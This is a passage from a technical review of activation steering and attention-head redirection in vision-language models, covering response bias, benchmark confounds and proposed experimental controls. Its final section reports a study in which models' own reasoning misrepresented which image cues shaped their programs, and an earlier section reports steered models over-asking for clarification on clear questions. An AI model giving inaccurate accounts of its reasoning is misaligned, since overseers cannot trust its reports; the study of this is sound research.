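| MAST, adversarial | 78.5% → 79.1% | 88.9% → 88.7% | 31.9% → 30.5% | 1.69 → 1.72 |

SteerVLM's rates could be off by about a point because the paper rounds its scores to one decimal place. SteerVLM reduced both hits and false alarms, so it made the model more reluctant to say "yes". On the adversarial questions, a model with the original d′ of 1.80 and no preference for either answer would score 81.6%, slightly more than SteerVLM achieved. A change in response bias could therefore explain the whole gain there. It explains less of the gain on popular and random objects, where removing the preference would give about 86% and 89%.

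MAST left hits almost unchanged and slightly reduced false alarms, which is consistent with better discrimination. But each group had only 22 to 35 fewer false alarms out of about 1,500 questions on absent objects. With that many questions, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.06. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after steering is more precise, but Chen and colleagues publish no significance test for POPE.

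The older methods in these papers show that accuracy can be misleading. When Chen and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition, the averaging method of Panickssery and colleagues, accuracy on popular objects fell from 85.1% to 84.1%. The vector had only made the model answer "yes" more often, which raised hits to 91.7% and false alarms to 23.6% and left d′ at 2.11.

The opposite happened with ML-ACT, a method that Sivakumar and colleagues compare with SteerVLM. On adversarial questions, its accuracy was 79.8%, the same as without steering, and its F1 was lower. Its hit rate was only 63%, but its false-alarm rate was 3%, giving a d′ of about 2.2, well above SteerVLM's 1.84. With so few false alarms, d′ depends heavily on the assumption of normal curves, so this doesn't prove that ML-ACT discriminates better. But it does show that the accuracy ranking partly reflects where each method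 sets its threshold.

### MAST's larger gains on multiple-choice questions

MAST did much better on CV-Bench, using a separate set of 128 support examples for each of four tasks.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5, unsteered | LLaVA-1.5, MAST | Qwen2-VL, unsteered | Qwen2-VL, MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 59.6% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 81.2% |
| Count | 47.5% | 53.8% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Distance | 23.3% | 39.6% | 77.7% | 82.7% |
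| Depth | 73.3% | 99.6% | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| Average | 50.9% | 68.0% | 77.4% | 80.8% |

Chen and colleagues argue that one average vector fails because different questions need different directions. For distance and depth, the vectors of different clusters are nearly at right angles to each other. The average of five unit vectors at right angles to each other has length 0.45 and points only partly toward any of them. When the researchers applied one average vector to every question at full strength, LLaVA-1.5 scored 47.4%, below its unsteered average.

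A version called MAST-PR also predicts the type of question and reweights the directions within each cluster. It raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy to 76.1%, but accuracy on depth questions fell to 90.4%. The classifier often mistook depth questions for distance questions, and deliberately using the distance weights for depth questions reduced accuracy on them to 12.1%.

LLaVA-1.5 scored suspiciously low on distance questions, which ask which of two objects is closer to a third. Guessing should score about 50%, but the model scored 23.3% without steering and still scored below 50% with MAST. Either it systematically chose the wrong object, or many of its answers had no option letter that the scoring could recognize. Chen and colleagues limited answers to 16 tokens and don't report how many were unreadable. If MAST made more answers readable, it could raise accuracy without changing how the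 model compares distances.

The vectors also come from correct and incorrect answers. If those answers are option letters, as the scoring suggests, a vector may mainly push the model toward one letter. MAST would then work somewhat like a lookup, finding similar support examples and steering the model toward their correct letters. In a test with 64 clusters per task instead of five, accuracy on spatial relations reached 100%. Each cluster contained only about two examples, so MAST was close to copying the answer from a nearby example.

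MAST could still be using information from the picture, because it compares questions by the activation at the last token of the prompt, which may already encode the correct option even when the model doesn't choose it. But the wording of the question could also reveal the correct option's letter. Running MAST without the pictures would show how much it relies on wording, and reordering the options would show whether it promotes particular letters.

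Chen and colleagues also tried a vector built without answers, by contrasting an instruction to ground the answer carefully in the image with an instruction to ignore the image. With all other settings unchanged, LLaVA-1.5's average on the validation questions fell from 47.3% to 22.0%. They note that a different pair of instructions might work better. Still, the result suggests that MAST's gains depend on the answers in its support examples rather than on a general increase in attention to the image.

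### Caution only where it is needed

Some questions have no single answer, such as "What is the man holding?" about a photograph of several men. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) steers models to respond to such questions in one of two ways. The model should ask which man the user means in tests with the ClearVQA dataset, and give a separate answer for each man in tests with the AQuA dataset. When the question is clear, it should just answer.

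One study built difference-in-means vectors from pairs of responses to ambiguous questions, where one response handles the ambiguity and the other picks a single interpretation. It tested Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL3.5 8B and Molmo2 8B. With steering alone, each model asked for clarification on fewer than 20% of the ambiguous questions in ClearVQA. Steering worked much better when combined with a written instruction. Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 44% of the ambiguous questions with the instruction alone and on 92% with both.

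The combination also made the models too cautious on clear questions. Averaged over models and datasets, they asked for clarification or listed several answers on 86.4% of the ambiguous questions and 66.3% of the clear ones. They handled 59.0% of all questions appropriately, down from 61.6% with the instruction alone.

The full method, AmbiSteer, adds a classifier that predicts from Qwen3-VL's activations whether a question is ambiguous. If it is, AmbiSteer adds the vector to encourage caution; otherwise it steers in the opposite direction. The rate of cautious responses fell slightly on ambiguous questions, to 73.6%, and much further on clear ones, to 17.0%. The share of questions handled appropriately rose to 77.0%. If cautious responses count as hits on ambiguous questions and as false alarms on clear ones, d′ rises from about 0.7 to 1.6.

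This improvement comes from the classifier. The models handled 56.2% of questions appropriately when the researchers chose the direction at random, and 87.7% when they chose it using the correct labels. The classifier doesn't always need the picture. On AQuA, a classifier that used only the question was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the full one. The picture mattered more on ClearVQA, where the question-only classifier was right 59.2% of the time and the full one 77.2%.

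Caution also didn't guarantee accurate descriptions. An annotator checked each model's responses to 50 ambiguous AQuA questions. Each model gave 9 to 16 responses that were the right kind but got something in the picture wrong.

### Whether the gains are visual

Gan and colleagues have good reasons to think that steering improves how models use images. They blocked attention to the image tokens after different layers, found where this hurt accuracy most, and steered in those layers. Their counting vector also worked on scenes they had not used to tune the layer or strength. With steering, accuracy reached 94% on counting questions, where the correct number varies, and 99.6% on depth questions. A model could not score that high by favoring the same answer every time.

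Control experiments strengthen the case for steering. Sivakumar and colleagues did not train their module on hallucination examples, yet it reduced false alarms in all three groups. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 68.0% on CV-Bench with MAST but 52.3% with a random vector of the same length. In LIFT's tests, random vectors slightly lowered average accuracy. LIFT also changed some of the intermediate reasoning about pictures. In a problem about frogs on an island, Qwen2.5-VL originally subtracted the frogs assumed to be in the water. With the base-model vector, it followed the island's edge and counted the frogs in each region.

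These results are strong evidence that some steered answers match the correct answers more closely for reasons other than response bias. They don't show whether the model encodes more of the picture, makes better use of what it already encodes, or gives its answer in a more readable form. The papers report only some of what a reader would need to check this:

| Study | "Yes" rates and false alarms | Length or form of answers | Prompt with and without steering |
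|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* | Accuracy only | Token limits, no lengths | Same |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Calculable from accuracy and F1 | No lengths in the main results | Steering uses two extra prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | Calculable for POPE only | Token limit, no lengths | Same |
| Riedler and colleagues | Rates for ambiguous and clear questions | Share of repetitive answers | Same |

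The extra prompts matter because SteerVLM's POPE results don't include a test in which LLaVA-1.5 simply reads the anti-hallucination prompt.

A model can also raise d′ by using clues from outside the picture, so a higher d′ doesn't prove that a gain is visual. In POPE's popular group, the absent objects are common ones, so an object's name may help predict the answer. MAST groups its support examples by object and could learn that "no" is usually correct for some objects. A researcher could test this by building the vectors with the real photographs, then replacing each photograph with a blank image when the model answers and scoring the answers against the original photographs' labels. If MAST still raised d′, the gain would have to come from the questions.

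## Redirecting attention to a chosen part of the image

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) redirected about 9% of a model's attention heads to one panel of a six-panel comic strip, and the model then described that panel 83.1% of the time. This is better evidence that the model uses the picture than a higher benchmark score, which can come from other sources, because a model can hardly describe one part of a picture without using that part. This kind of steering controls which part of the picture the model uses, but not which attribute it uses there, because an object's color and shape occupy the same part of the picture.

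### What an attention head computes

An attention head compares a query vector q at the current position with a key vector k at each available position, and the better the match, the more it takes of that position's value vector v. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weights and the output are

aⱼ = softmax(q·kⱼ + bⱼ)

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ

The term bⱼ is normally 0 for every position the head can attend to. To redirect a head, Gandikota and Bau add a number δ to bⱼ for image tokens in the target panel, subtract δ for those in the other panels, and leave bⱼ unchanged for text tokens.

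If a head gives 40% of its attention to text, 10% to the target panel and 50% to the other panels, setting δ = 1 changes these shares to 47%, 32% and 21%. With δ = 10, the target panel gets 99.98%. Only the scores before the softmax stay the same for text, although Gandikota and Bau say that attention to text is untouched. At the strength they use, δ = 10,000, a redirected head puts almost no attention on text, which may be why redirecting every head destroys the output.

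### Finding the heads that follow the question

Gandikota and Bau first tried ordinary steering vectors. They built one from the difference in mean activations between prompts with and without "Read the comic in reverse". Adding it at a single layer between 20 and 28 made the model count panels from the right. But when they built vectors for all 720 possible orders of six panels, steering worked 91.3% of the time for the reverse order and only about 40% of the time for the others. They concluded that a single direction could not handle requests for arbitrary panels, and looked for individual attention heads instead.

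In Qwen3-VL 8B, they asked what was happening in each panel in turn and recorded how much attention each head gave to each panel from the last position of the prompt. If A(k, k) is the attention to panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips, then

gaze score = (1/6) Σ A(k, k)

They called the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, gaze heads. Most are in layers 20 to 28 of 36.

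The score can also be high for heads whose attention doesn't depend on the question. A head that always gives 15% of its attention to every panel scores 0.15, while one that gives 10% to the panel the question is about and nothing to the rest scores 0.10. Subtracting the average attention to the other panels would correct this. As a group, though, the chosen heads do follow the text. When the model narrated a strip freely, their attention moved from panel to panel with the narration, and it moved backwards when the prompt asked for the reverse order.

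### How often the description follows

For the main test, Gandikota and Bau steered the model toward each panel of 500 new strips and asked "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?" For one strip, the answer without steering was that a dog goes on a camping adventure. When the gaze heads were directed at different panels, the answers described a crab playing with a dog, a dog chasing butterflies, or a campfire. Claude Sonnet, which was not told the target, picked the panel that each answer described best. Random guessing would pick the target 16.7% of the time.

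| Heads redirected | Answers that described the target panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads with unusually high attention to the image | 69.0% |
| 100 heads with attention concentrated in a small area | 60.2% |
| 100 random other heads from layers 20–35 | 14.6% |
| 100 random heads from the lower half of gaze scores | 38.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

The two random controls differ by 24 points, so the result depends on which one is used. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) criticizes the study for using a single random draw and a language model as the judge, and recommends many draws matched by layer. The scoring also counts an answer as a miss if it is nearly identical to the unsteered one, even when it describes the target panel. This probably lowers scores more for random heads than for gaze heads.

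The 83.1% is also the highest of several results on the same strips. Accuracy was 76.3% with 75 heads and 79.4% with 125, and it ranged from 64.7% to 83.1% across five wordings of the question. Even the lowest result is far above the stronger random control.

The target can change in the middle of an answer. Gandikota and Bau switched it to a different panel every 50 tokens, in scrambled order, and 71.1% of the segments described the scheduled panel, compared with 16.4% when they used random heads. The model still numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3, but described the panels in the scrambled order.

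On photographs, steering toward an object's location made the model name the object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when steering random heads. This result is less reliable because the judge knew the target, and a second object of the same kind elsewhere in the photograph could produce a false success.

The best accuracy was 63% to 73% in six other models, after Gandikota and Bau chose the number of heads for each. It was only 39% in LLaVA-1.5, 35% in LLaVA-NeXT and 8% in Bunny. In these three, the image encoder stays fixed while the language model learns to use images. In the more steerable models, the encoder is trained too. Gandikota and Bau suggest that this may explain the gap, but only as a hypothesis, since the models differ in other ways.

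These results are better evidence that the model used the picture than most results in this field. A vector for "fish" can promote the word "fish" whatever the picture shows, but the number δ is the same for every token in the target panel and contains no information about crabs or campfires, so the model must get that information from the image tokens. The panel borders mark the source of the information slightly imprecisely, because earlier layers can carry information from one panel into the tokens of a later one.

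### How the model finds the place to read

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested gaze heads again, using activation patching and no language-model judge. The test pictures have four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" In Qwen3-VL 8B, one group of heads uses the word "star" to find the matching panel. A second group carries the panel's location to the last position, where gaze heads read the letter.

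Selecting heads by their effect on the answer identified 32 gaze heads, 23 of which were among the original 100. When these heads' queries were replaced with queries from a run whose answer was in another panel, the model gave the letter in that panel 74.0% of the time. The rate was 64.2% with the original 100 heads and 0.0% with random heads from the same layers.

Gaze heads can control the answer, but they are not the only way information from the image reaches it. With the 32 heads blocked from the image, 88.2% of answers were still correct, because text positions between "star" and the end of the prompt had also received information about the letter. When those positions were blocked as well, only 2.6% were correct. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* found a stronger dependence in a different task, locating an object from a description, where masking just 20 heads reduced accuracy by up to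 80 points.

Replacing the queries also doesn't work equally well for every location. In a version with several matching panels, it moved the answer to another matching panel in 88.2% of cases, but to a panel with the wrong shape in only 22.4%. When the heads also received keys from a picture with the right shape in that panel, the second figure rose to 85.1%. The match between query and key therefore seems to depend on content as well as place. The comic-strip method overrides this match by setting the attention scores directly.

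Color can guide the search in the same way. The heads that find the star also find the right panel for "What is the letter inside the red circle?" For "the red star", replacing their queries at "red" changed the color they searched for in 78.6% of cases, and replacing them at "star" changed the shape in 85.9%. The model uses color and shape here only to locate the panel, and its answer is a letter, so these results don't show how much weight it gives to color or shape when it identifies an object.

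### Steering with several marked regions

Some questions require the model to compare several regions. *Referring Multiple Regions with Large Multimodal Models via Contextual Latent Steering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called CSteer. It builds on Set-of-Mark prompting, in which a user draws numbered marks on the image and refers to regions by number. Models given several marks sometimes confuse the numbers or leave out a region.

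To build the steering vectors, Xing and colleagues collect a vision-language model's incorrect descriptions of marked regions and have a text-only model such as GPT-4o correct them using reference captions. They run the vision-language model on both versions and, at each layer, subtract the mean of the last activations for the incorrect descriptions from the mean for the corrected ones. They add the resulting vectors at marker tokens such as "[1]", in early layers for markers in the question and in middle to late layers for markers in the answer.

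The table shows accuracy on GAR-Bench, a set of questions about marked regions.

| Model and type of question | No marks | Marks only | Marks and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, multiple choice | 39.3% | 63.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, open-ended | 31.8% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| InternVL3.5 8B, multiple choice | 38.2% | 50.9% | 53.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B, open-ended | 38.7% | 39.2% | 43.1% |

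The published percentages are consistent with a test of 424 multiple-choice and 204 open-ended questions. If so, steering gave Qwen3-VL only eight more correct multiple-choice answers, of which five were about position, two about color, one about relations and none about shape or texture. It also gave ten more correct open-ended answers. Most of the improvement over the unmarked image comes from the marks alone, except for InternVL3.5 on open-ended questions.

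A CSteer vector is also harder to interpret than a redirected head. The corrected descriptions match the regions better, but they contain another model's wording, so the vector may encode some of that model's style. GAR-Bench asks about colors and shapes, but each question specifies which attribute to report, so the scores don't measure which attributes the model relies on.

### Why location does not determine the attribute

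Redirecting attention changes the weights aⱼ in the formula for a head's output, which determine how much the head takes from each position, but not the value vectors vⱼ. Suppose a token showing a blue strawberry has the value vector (3, 4), where the first number represents color and the second shape, and all other tokens have (0, 0). Raising attention to the strawberry from 20% to 100% changes the output from (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4). Both attributes become five times stronger, so the ratio between them stays the same.

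In a real picture, an object's outline is at its edge and its texture is spread across its surface, so redirecting attention to the edge alone might favor shape. Gandikota and Bau target whole panels and rectangular boxes, which include both outline and texture.

Choosing different heads could also favor one attribute, because heads differ in what they extract. *V-SEAM* (2025) ranks separate sets of heads for questions about color, material and spatial relations in LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that copying the outputs of their 32 gaze heads from another run transferred a plain shape in 82.0% of cases, but a small drawing of an object in only 9.8%. A new search found a set of 32 heads, including some of the gaze heads, that transferred the drawing in 86.1% of cases.

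*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) uses activation patching to look for heads that retrieve an object's features rather than use its position. If some of these heads retrieve mainly color, strengthening their outputs might increase the model's reliance on color without moving its attention. The color prompt that Song and colleagues placed before a picture may be another way to do this, since it strengthened the encoding of color in the object's image tokens and so probably changed their value vectors as well.

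### A proposed test with attention held fixed

A researcher could combine the two kinds of control in a test that none of the studies above ran. They would show the model a cue-conflict picture, such as a cat with elephant skin, and ask for a one-word answer to "What animal is this?" In the first run, they would leave the model unsteered and record every head's attention weights. In the second, they would add a vector meant to increase reliance on texture and replace each head's attention weights with the recorded ones.

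If the answer changes from "cat" to "elephant" while the attention weights are fixed, attention to different tokens cannot be the cause. The vector must have changed what the heads extract from the same tokens, how later layers use it, or the scores of the answer words. Building the vector from pictures without cats or elephants would make it less likely that the vector simply pushes the model toward the word "elephant". The researcher should also repeat the steered run without fixing the weights. If "elephant" appears only when the weights can change, the vector probably works by shifting attention within the object, perhaps from its outline to its surface.

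Placing a second picture on the right, such as a car with the texture of bottles, would allow the researcher to vary location and attribute separately. The question would become "What is this?", and the gaze heads would point to one picture at a time. Each combination predicts a different answer:

| Location of attention | Answer by shape | Answer by texture |
|---|---|---|
| Left picture | Cat | Elephant |
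| Right picture | Car | Bottle |

If the original answer is "cat", redirecting the gaze heads should change it to "car", applying the texture vector should change it to "elephant", and doing both should change it to "bottle". If the texture vector alone produced "car", it would have changed the location instead of the attribute.

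## Testing whether visual reasoning changed

Steering can change a model's answer because the model represents different content in the picture, relies on a different attribute, answers a different question, or favors certain answers regardless of what the picture shows. No single test can distinguish these four explanations, but several easy-to-run tests together can, using only the model's answers. Measurements inside the model are harder to interpret, and the model's own account of its reasoning is even weaker evidence.

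### Crossing the two attributes

Suppose a researcher builds a vector to increase a model's reliance on color. Shown a blue strawberry and asked "What fruit is this?", the model answers "strawberry" before steering and "blueberry" afterwards. The vector may have worked as intended. Or it may have made the model represent a smooth, round fruit, treat the question as "Which fruit has this color?", or give the word "blueberry" a higher score.

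The blue strawberry can't separate these explanations, because all four lead to "blueberry". The researcher needs every combination of the two shapes and the two colors:

| Picture | Before steering | New content | More reliance on color | New question | Preference for "blueberry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red strawberry | Strawberry | Blueberry | Strawberry | Strawberry | Blueberry |
| Blue strawberry | Strawberry | Blueberry | Blueberry | Blueberry | Blueberry |
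| Blueberry recolored red | Blueberry | Blueberry | Strawberry | Strawberry | Blueberry |
| Ordinary blueberry | Blueberry | Blueberry | Blueberry | Blueberry | Blueberry |

If the steered model calls the red strawberry a blueberry, greater reliance on color cannot explain the answer, because neither the strawberry's color nor its shape suggests a blueberry. But the model's answers still cannot distinguish new content from a preference for "blueberry", or greater reliance on color from a new question, because the two explanations in each pair predict the same answers.

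Questions that depend on shape without naming the fruit can help distinguish a change in what the model represents from a preference for a word. The researcher could show the blue strawberry and ask whether the fruit has a pointed tip. A model that represents a round fruit should answer no, while one that only favors the word "blueberry" should still answer yes. "Yes" should be correct for half of the questions, so that a preference for "yes" or "no" can't produce the result. But a model that identifies the fruit as a blueberry might infer a round shape from the name. Asking about details that vary from one strawberry to the next, such as the number of leaves on top, avoids this problem.

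An image of a gray strawberry can help distinguish a model that gives color more weight from one that is answering a different question, "Which fruit has this color?" Because gray doesn't suggest any fruit, the first model should rely on shape and answer "strawberry", while the second should guess or object. A strawberry with a faint blue tint provides another check. If the tint is faint enough, the first model should still answer "strawberry", but the second should answer "blueberry" as soon as it can identify the tint. This check assumes that models weigh color and shape gradually, which may not hold for every model.

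### What the other tests predict

The table uses the same vector and, unless otherwise noted, the blue strawberry. The predictions describe the simplest version of each explanation, but several explanations may apply to a real vector at once.

| Test | New content | More reliance on color | New question | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder or rename the options | Same fruit | Same fruit | Same fruit | Choice follows the favored letter, position or word |
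| Replace the picture with a blank one | May still report a blueberry | No shift | No shift toward "blueberry" | Same shift as with a picture |
| Ask about the tip or the leaves | Answers fit a blueberry | Answers fit the strawberry | Answers may turn to color | Answers fit the strawberry |
| Test other skills, such as counting | Errors about the changed object | Errors only where color misleads | Answers may turn to color | Errors where the favored answer is available |
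| Add random vectors of the same length | Rarely insert a blueberry | Rarely favor color | Rarely produce this question | May favor some answers, but different ones each time |
| Use the best prompt instead | Hard to reproduce without naming the fruit | "Judge by color" may match it | Asking the new question should match it | Recommending "blueberry" may match it |
| Raise the strength on new pictures | Red strawberries change too | Red strawberries stay the same | Red strawberries stay the same | Every picture gets the same answer |

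Renaming the options is a stricter test than reordering them. The researcher could tell the model to write "dax" for a strawberry and "wug" for a blueberry. There is no obvious reason why a vector that only raises the score of "blueberry" would also raise the score of "wug". The rule for reading answers should stay fixed. Gavrikov and colleagues asked for a letter only, but some models added the class name, gave the name alone or wrote a sentence. They accepted any answer that simple processing could recover and counted the rest as wrong. Under this rule, a vector can raise accuracy just by making answers easier to read.

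Testing with a blank picture does little to distinguish new content from response bias, because a vector added to the image tokens can insert new content, such as a blueberry, even when the picture is blank. Blank pictures are more useful for checking gains in accuracy. If steering raises a benchmark score by 5 points with or without the real pictures, the gain isn't visual.

Steering can damage a model in ways that the target task doesn't reveal, so researchers should also test other skills. In November 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reported that steering vectors tend to reduce text models' performance, often by a large amount, and that many studies ignore or underestimate this. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring perplexity on well-written text, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the words that actually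 follow.

### Fair comparisons with random vectors and prompts

A random vector is a fairly weak baseline. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d in size. Savietto and colleagues report that each image token in Qwen2.5-VL 7B has 3,584 numbers, so the typical similarity is about 0.017. A random vector of length 10 therefore typically moves an activation by only about 0.17 along the direction for blue. If a color vector has a larger effect than a random vector, its direction matters, but it may still encode a preference for a word.

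For a stronger control, the researcher randomly splits the pictures used to build the color vector into two groups, subtracts one group's average activation from the other's, and scales the result to the color vector's length. The resulting vector lies among directions that the model uses. A vector for an unrelated attribute, such as size, is another good control. The researcher should repeat the test with many control vectors of either kind, since a single vector can have an unusually weak or strong effect.

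Vector length also affects comparisons between attributes. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers steered CLIP's representation of color words printed in colored ink. They subtracted the vector for the current ink color or word and added another, which changes the content of an attribute but not the model's preference between ink and word. The ink vectors had an average length of 2.99 and an average cosine similarity of about 0.79. At full length, replacing one with another therefore moves the representation by about

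2.99 × √(2 × (1 − 0.79)) ≈ 1.9

The word vectors averaged 6.36 in length and were more distinct from each other, so the same operation moves the representation by more than 4.1. If words are easier to steer than ink colors, this larger shift could be the reason.

Researchers should compare the vector with a prompt developed from the same data. If they used 200 labeled pictures to build the vector and choose its strength, they should use the same 200 to search for a prompt or to supply worked examples. They should then score both on new pictures, preferably with new objects and colors. A vector that only matches the best prompt may still be useful, but it doesn't demonstrate a new kind of control.

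The researcher should also choose one steering strength for all pictures before seeing the final test set, then publish results for a range of strengths.

### A matching test with balanced positions

An average can hide response bias or make it look like reliance on color. In a constructed example, each item has a reference picture, A, and two candidates, B and C. If A is a red square, B might be a red circle, which matches A in color, and C a blue square, which matches it in shape. The question is "Which picture is more like A?"

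The color match is B in half the items and C in the other half. The items use red, blue, green and yellow equally often, so the color match is red in a quarter of them, the shape match is red in another quarter, and neither is red in the remaining half. The model answers with a letter in one version of the test and with a phrase, such as "the red circle", in the other. Before steering, it chooses the color match 50% of the time in every group.

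The table shows the share of color matches after steering. The letter row is for the version with letters, and the word row is for the version with phrases.

| Effect of the vector | Color match is B | Color match is C | Color match is red | Shape match is red | Neither is red | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliance on color | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Preference for the letter B | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
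| Preference for the word "red" | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Greater reliance on color raises color matches in both positions and for every color. A preference for B raises color matches when the matching candidate is B and lowers them equally when it is A, so the average stays at 50% and the vector appears to do nothing. A preference for "red" changes only the items with a red candidate. If every reference picture had been red, this preference would have raised the overall rate of color matches to 80%, just as greater reliance on color does.

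A vector can also have two effects at once. To separate them, the researcher can use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of color matches. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a share of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. If L_B is the log-odds when the color match is B, and L_C the log-odds when it is C, then

reliance on color = (L_B + L_C)/2

preference for B = (L_B − L_C)/2

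Suppose each effect alone would produce log-odds of 1.39, or 80%, and the two add up. When the color match is B, the log-odds are 2.77, or 94%. When it is C, the effects cancel and the share is 50%. Averaging the two shares gives 72%, which understates the reliance on color, but the formulas recover 1.39 for both effects.

With 100 items in each position, each percentage has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. That is precise enough to distinguish 80% from 20%, but not 55% from 50%.

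The matching test doesn't rule out the other two explanations. A vector that prevented the model from representing shape would also raise color matches in both positions. Asking whether each candidate has corners would reveal this. A vector that turned the question into "Which picture has the same color as A?" would produce the same pattern. In this test, that explanation is almost the same as attribute reliance, because "more like A" doesn't specify which attribute matters. "What fruit is this?" would separate the two better because it specifies the task.

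### Evidence from inside the model

Redrawing a picture from the steered image tokens could test directly whether steering changed the represented content. Li and colleagues redrew pictures of altered animals from image tokens. For one Gemma model, the redrawn objects' areas overlapped with those in the altered pictures by 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary versions, where 1 is a perfect match. After Savietto and colleagues' color swap, a red rose should come out blue. A vector added only at the last text position can't change the earlier image tokens, so the redrawn rose would stay red whatever the model answered. But a blue rose would show only what the tokens encode, and the answer might depend on something else.

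Savietto and colleagues report that their vectors for combinations of color and shape vary along independent axes, which suggests that a researcher could change color without disturbing shape. The researcher would still need to test shape questions for off-target effects, because later layers may not process the two axes independently.

Ranking heads by attention alone can miss much of the mechanism. Gandikota and colleagues compared the heads they had found by patching with Gandikota and Bau's original ranking, which used only attention. The top 200 heads in that ranking include 29 of the 32 that read the letter in the chosen panel. But the top 100 include only 3 of the 18 that help select the panel by matching the word "star" to it, and about 1.6 would be expected by chance.

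*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tests whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are supposed to represent, using sparse autoencoders to break down vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model. Across four steering methods and five layers, the autoencoder's entry for the right concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. Vectors can apparently steer a model without containing the matching entry. However, the result may be partly due to the autoencoder, which was trained to approximate whole activations, while many steering vectors are differences between activations. Such a difference can reduce some concepts as well as increase others, but the ReLU function discards negative amounts. The labels on the entries could also be wrong.

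### One vector for four tasks

Researchers have good reason to hesitate before calling a vector that raises color matches "the color vector", because the same vector may do something else at another strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (November 2026) used gradient descent to learn a single vector v and four strengths for a language model. At each strength, the vector steered the model toward a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment.

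Hewitt also learned two vectors, v₁ and v₂, each of which steered the model toward a different task. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, steered it toward an unrelated third task. These results contradict two ideas that often accompany the linear representation hypothesis. One is that moving further along a direction means more of the same concept, and the other is that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

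A toy example shows how strength can select the task. Let the remaining layers compute two quantities from the strength α:

task 1 = ReLU(α − 1) − 2 ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

task 2 = ReLU(α − 4) − 2 ReLU(α − 5) + ReLU(α − 6)

Increasing α from 2 to 5 along the same direction changes task 1 from 1 to 0 and task 2 from 0 to 1. A language model's layers are also nonlinear, so steering more strongly in one direction won't necessarily produce more of the same behavior.

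These vectors were trained for this purpose, so the experiments show that such directions exist but not that they are common. Hewitt anticipates and rejects the objection that a difference-in-means vector might behave more predictably. He sees no reason to call an average of activations more natural than a learned vector, and he argues that learned vectors steer better. He also accepts that some directions may really be linear, so the weaker claim of Ostermann and colleagues, that the structure is often linear enough to be useful, could still hold.

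A name such as "color vector" should cover only the layer, strengths and kinds of picture that the researcher tested. If the vector raises color matches at α = 1, someone who wants to use it at α = 3 has to repeat the tests at that strength, including those for off-target effects. A color vector and a texture vector that each work alone also need to be tested together.

### Why the model's explanation cannot settle the matter

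Asking the model which attribute it used would be convenient. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models report the influence of pictures. They steered the models by putting a picture in the prompt, without changing their activations. The models had to write a short program that lists the values in a branching data structure, either recursively, with a function that calls itself, or iteratively, with a loop.

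The prompt included a colored symbol and told the model to look at it when choosing a strategy. The researchers used 288 symbols (24 shapes in 12 colors) and sampled 20 programs for each. Without a symbol, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always used a loop, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote recursive programs 40% of the time. With a red heart, Claude and GPT-5.4 wrote recursive programs every time.

Pictures of random noise and photographs of animals did not push the models toward recursion. Written captions such as "An image of a red heart" did not have the same effects as the symbols, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.31 across the library. Shuffling the pixels, which keeps the colors but destroys the shape, weakened the effect in Claude and Gemini. The effect nearly disappeared in Claude and GPT-5.4 when the prompt no longer told the model to choose a strategy.

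The models' interpretations of the symbols matched their behavior poorly. When asked whether each symbol suggested recursion or iteration, the models gave answers that correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.31) with the symbol's effect on their programs. Claude always said one branching arrow suggested recursion, but it never wrote a recursive program when given that arrow. All the programs it wrote with a plain triangle were recursive, though it said the triangle suggested iteration.

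Tartaglini and colleagues also examined the reasoning that Gemini and GPT-5.4 wrote before the program. They counted a symbol as having an effect if it changed the share of recursive programs by at least 10 percentage points.

| What the reasoning says about the symbol | Gemini, effect | Gemini, no effect | GPT-5.4, effect | GPT-5.4, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is relevant | 25.0% | 19.3% | 50.4% | 74.7% |
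| It is irrelevant | 71.5% | 77.9% | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| No mention | 3.5% | 2.8% | 32.7% | 9.6% |

Gemini described a symbol as relevant almost as often when the symbol had no effect as when it had one. GPT-5.4 did so more often when the symbol had no effect. Treating "relevant" as a "yes" answer gives a d′ of about 0.2 for Gemini and −0.7 for GPT-5.4, so Gemini's reasoning was nearly uninformative about whether a symbol had an effect, and GPT-5.4's was misleading.

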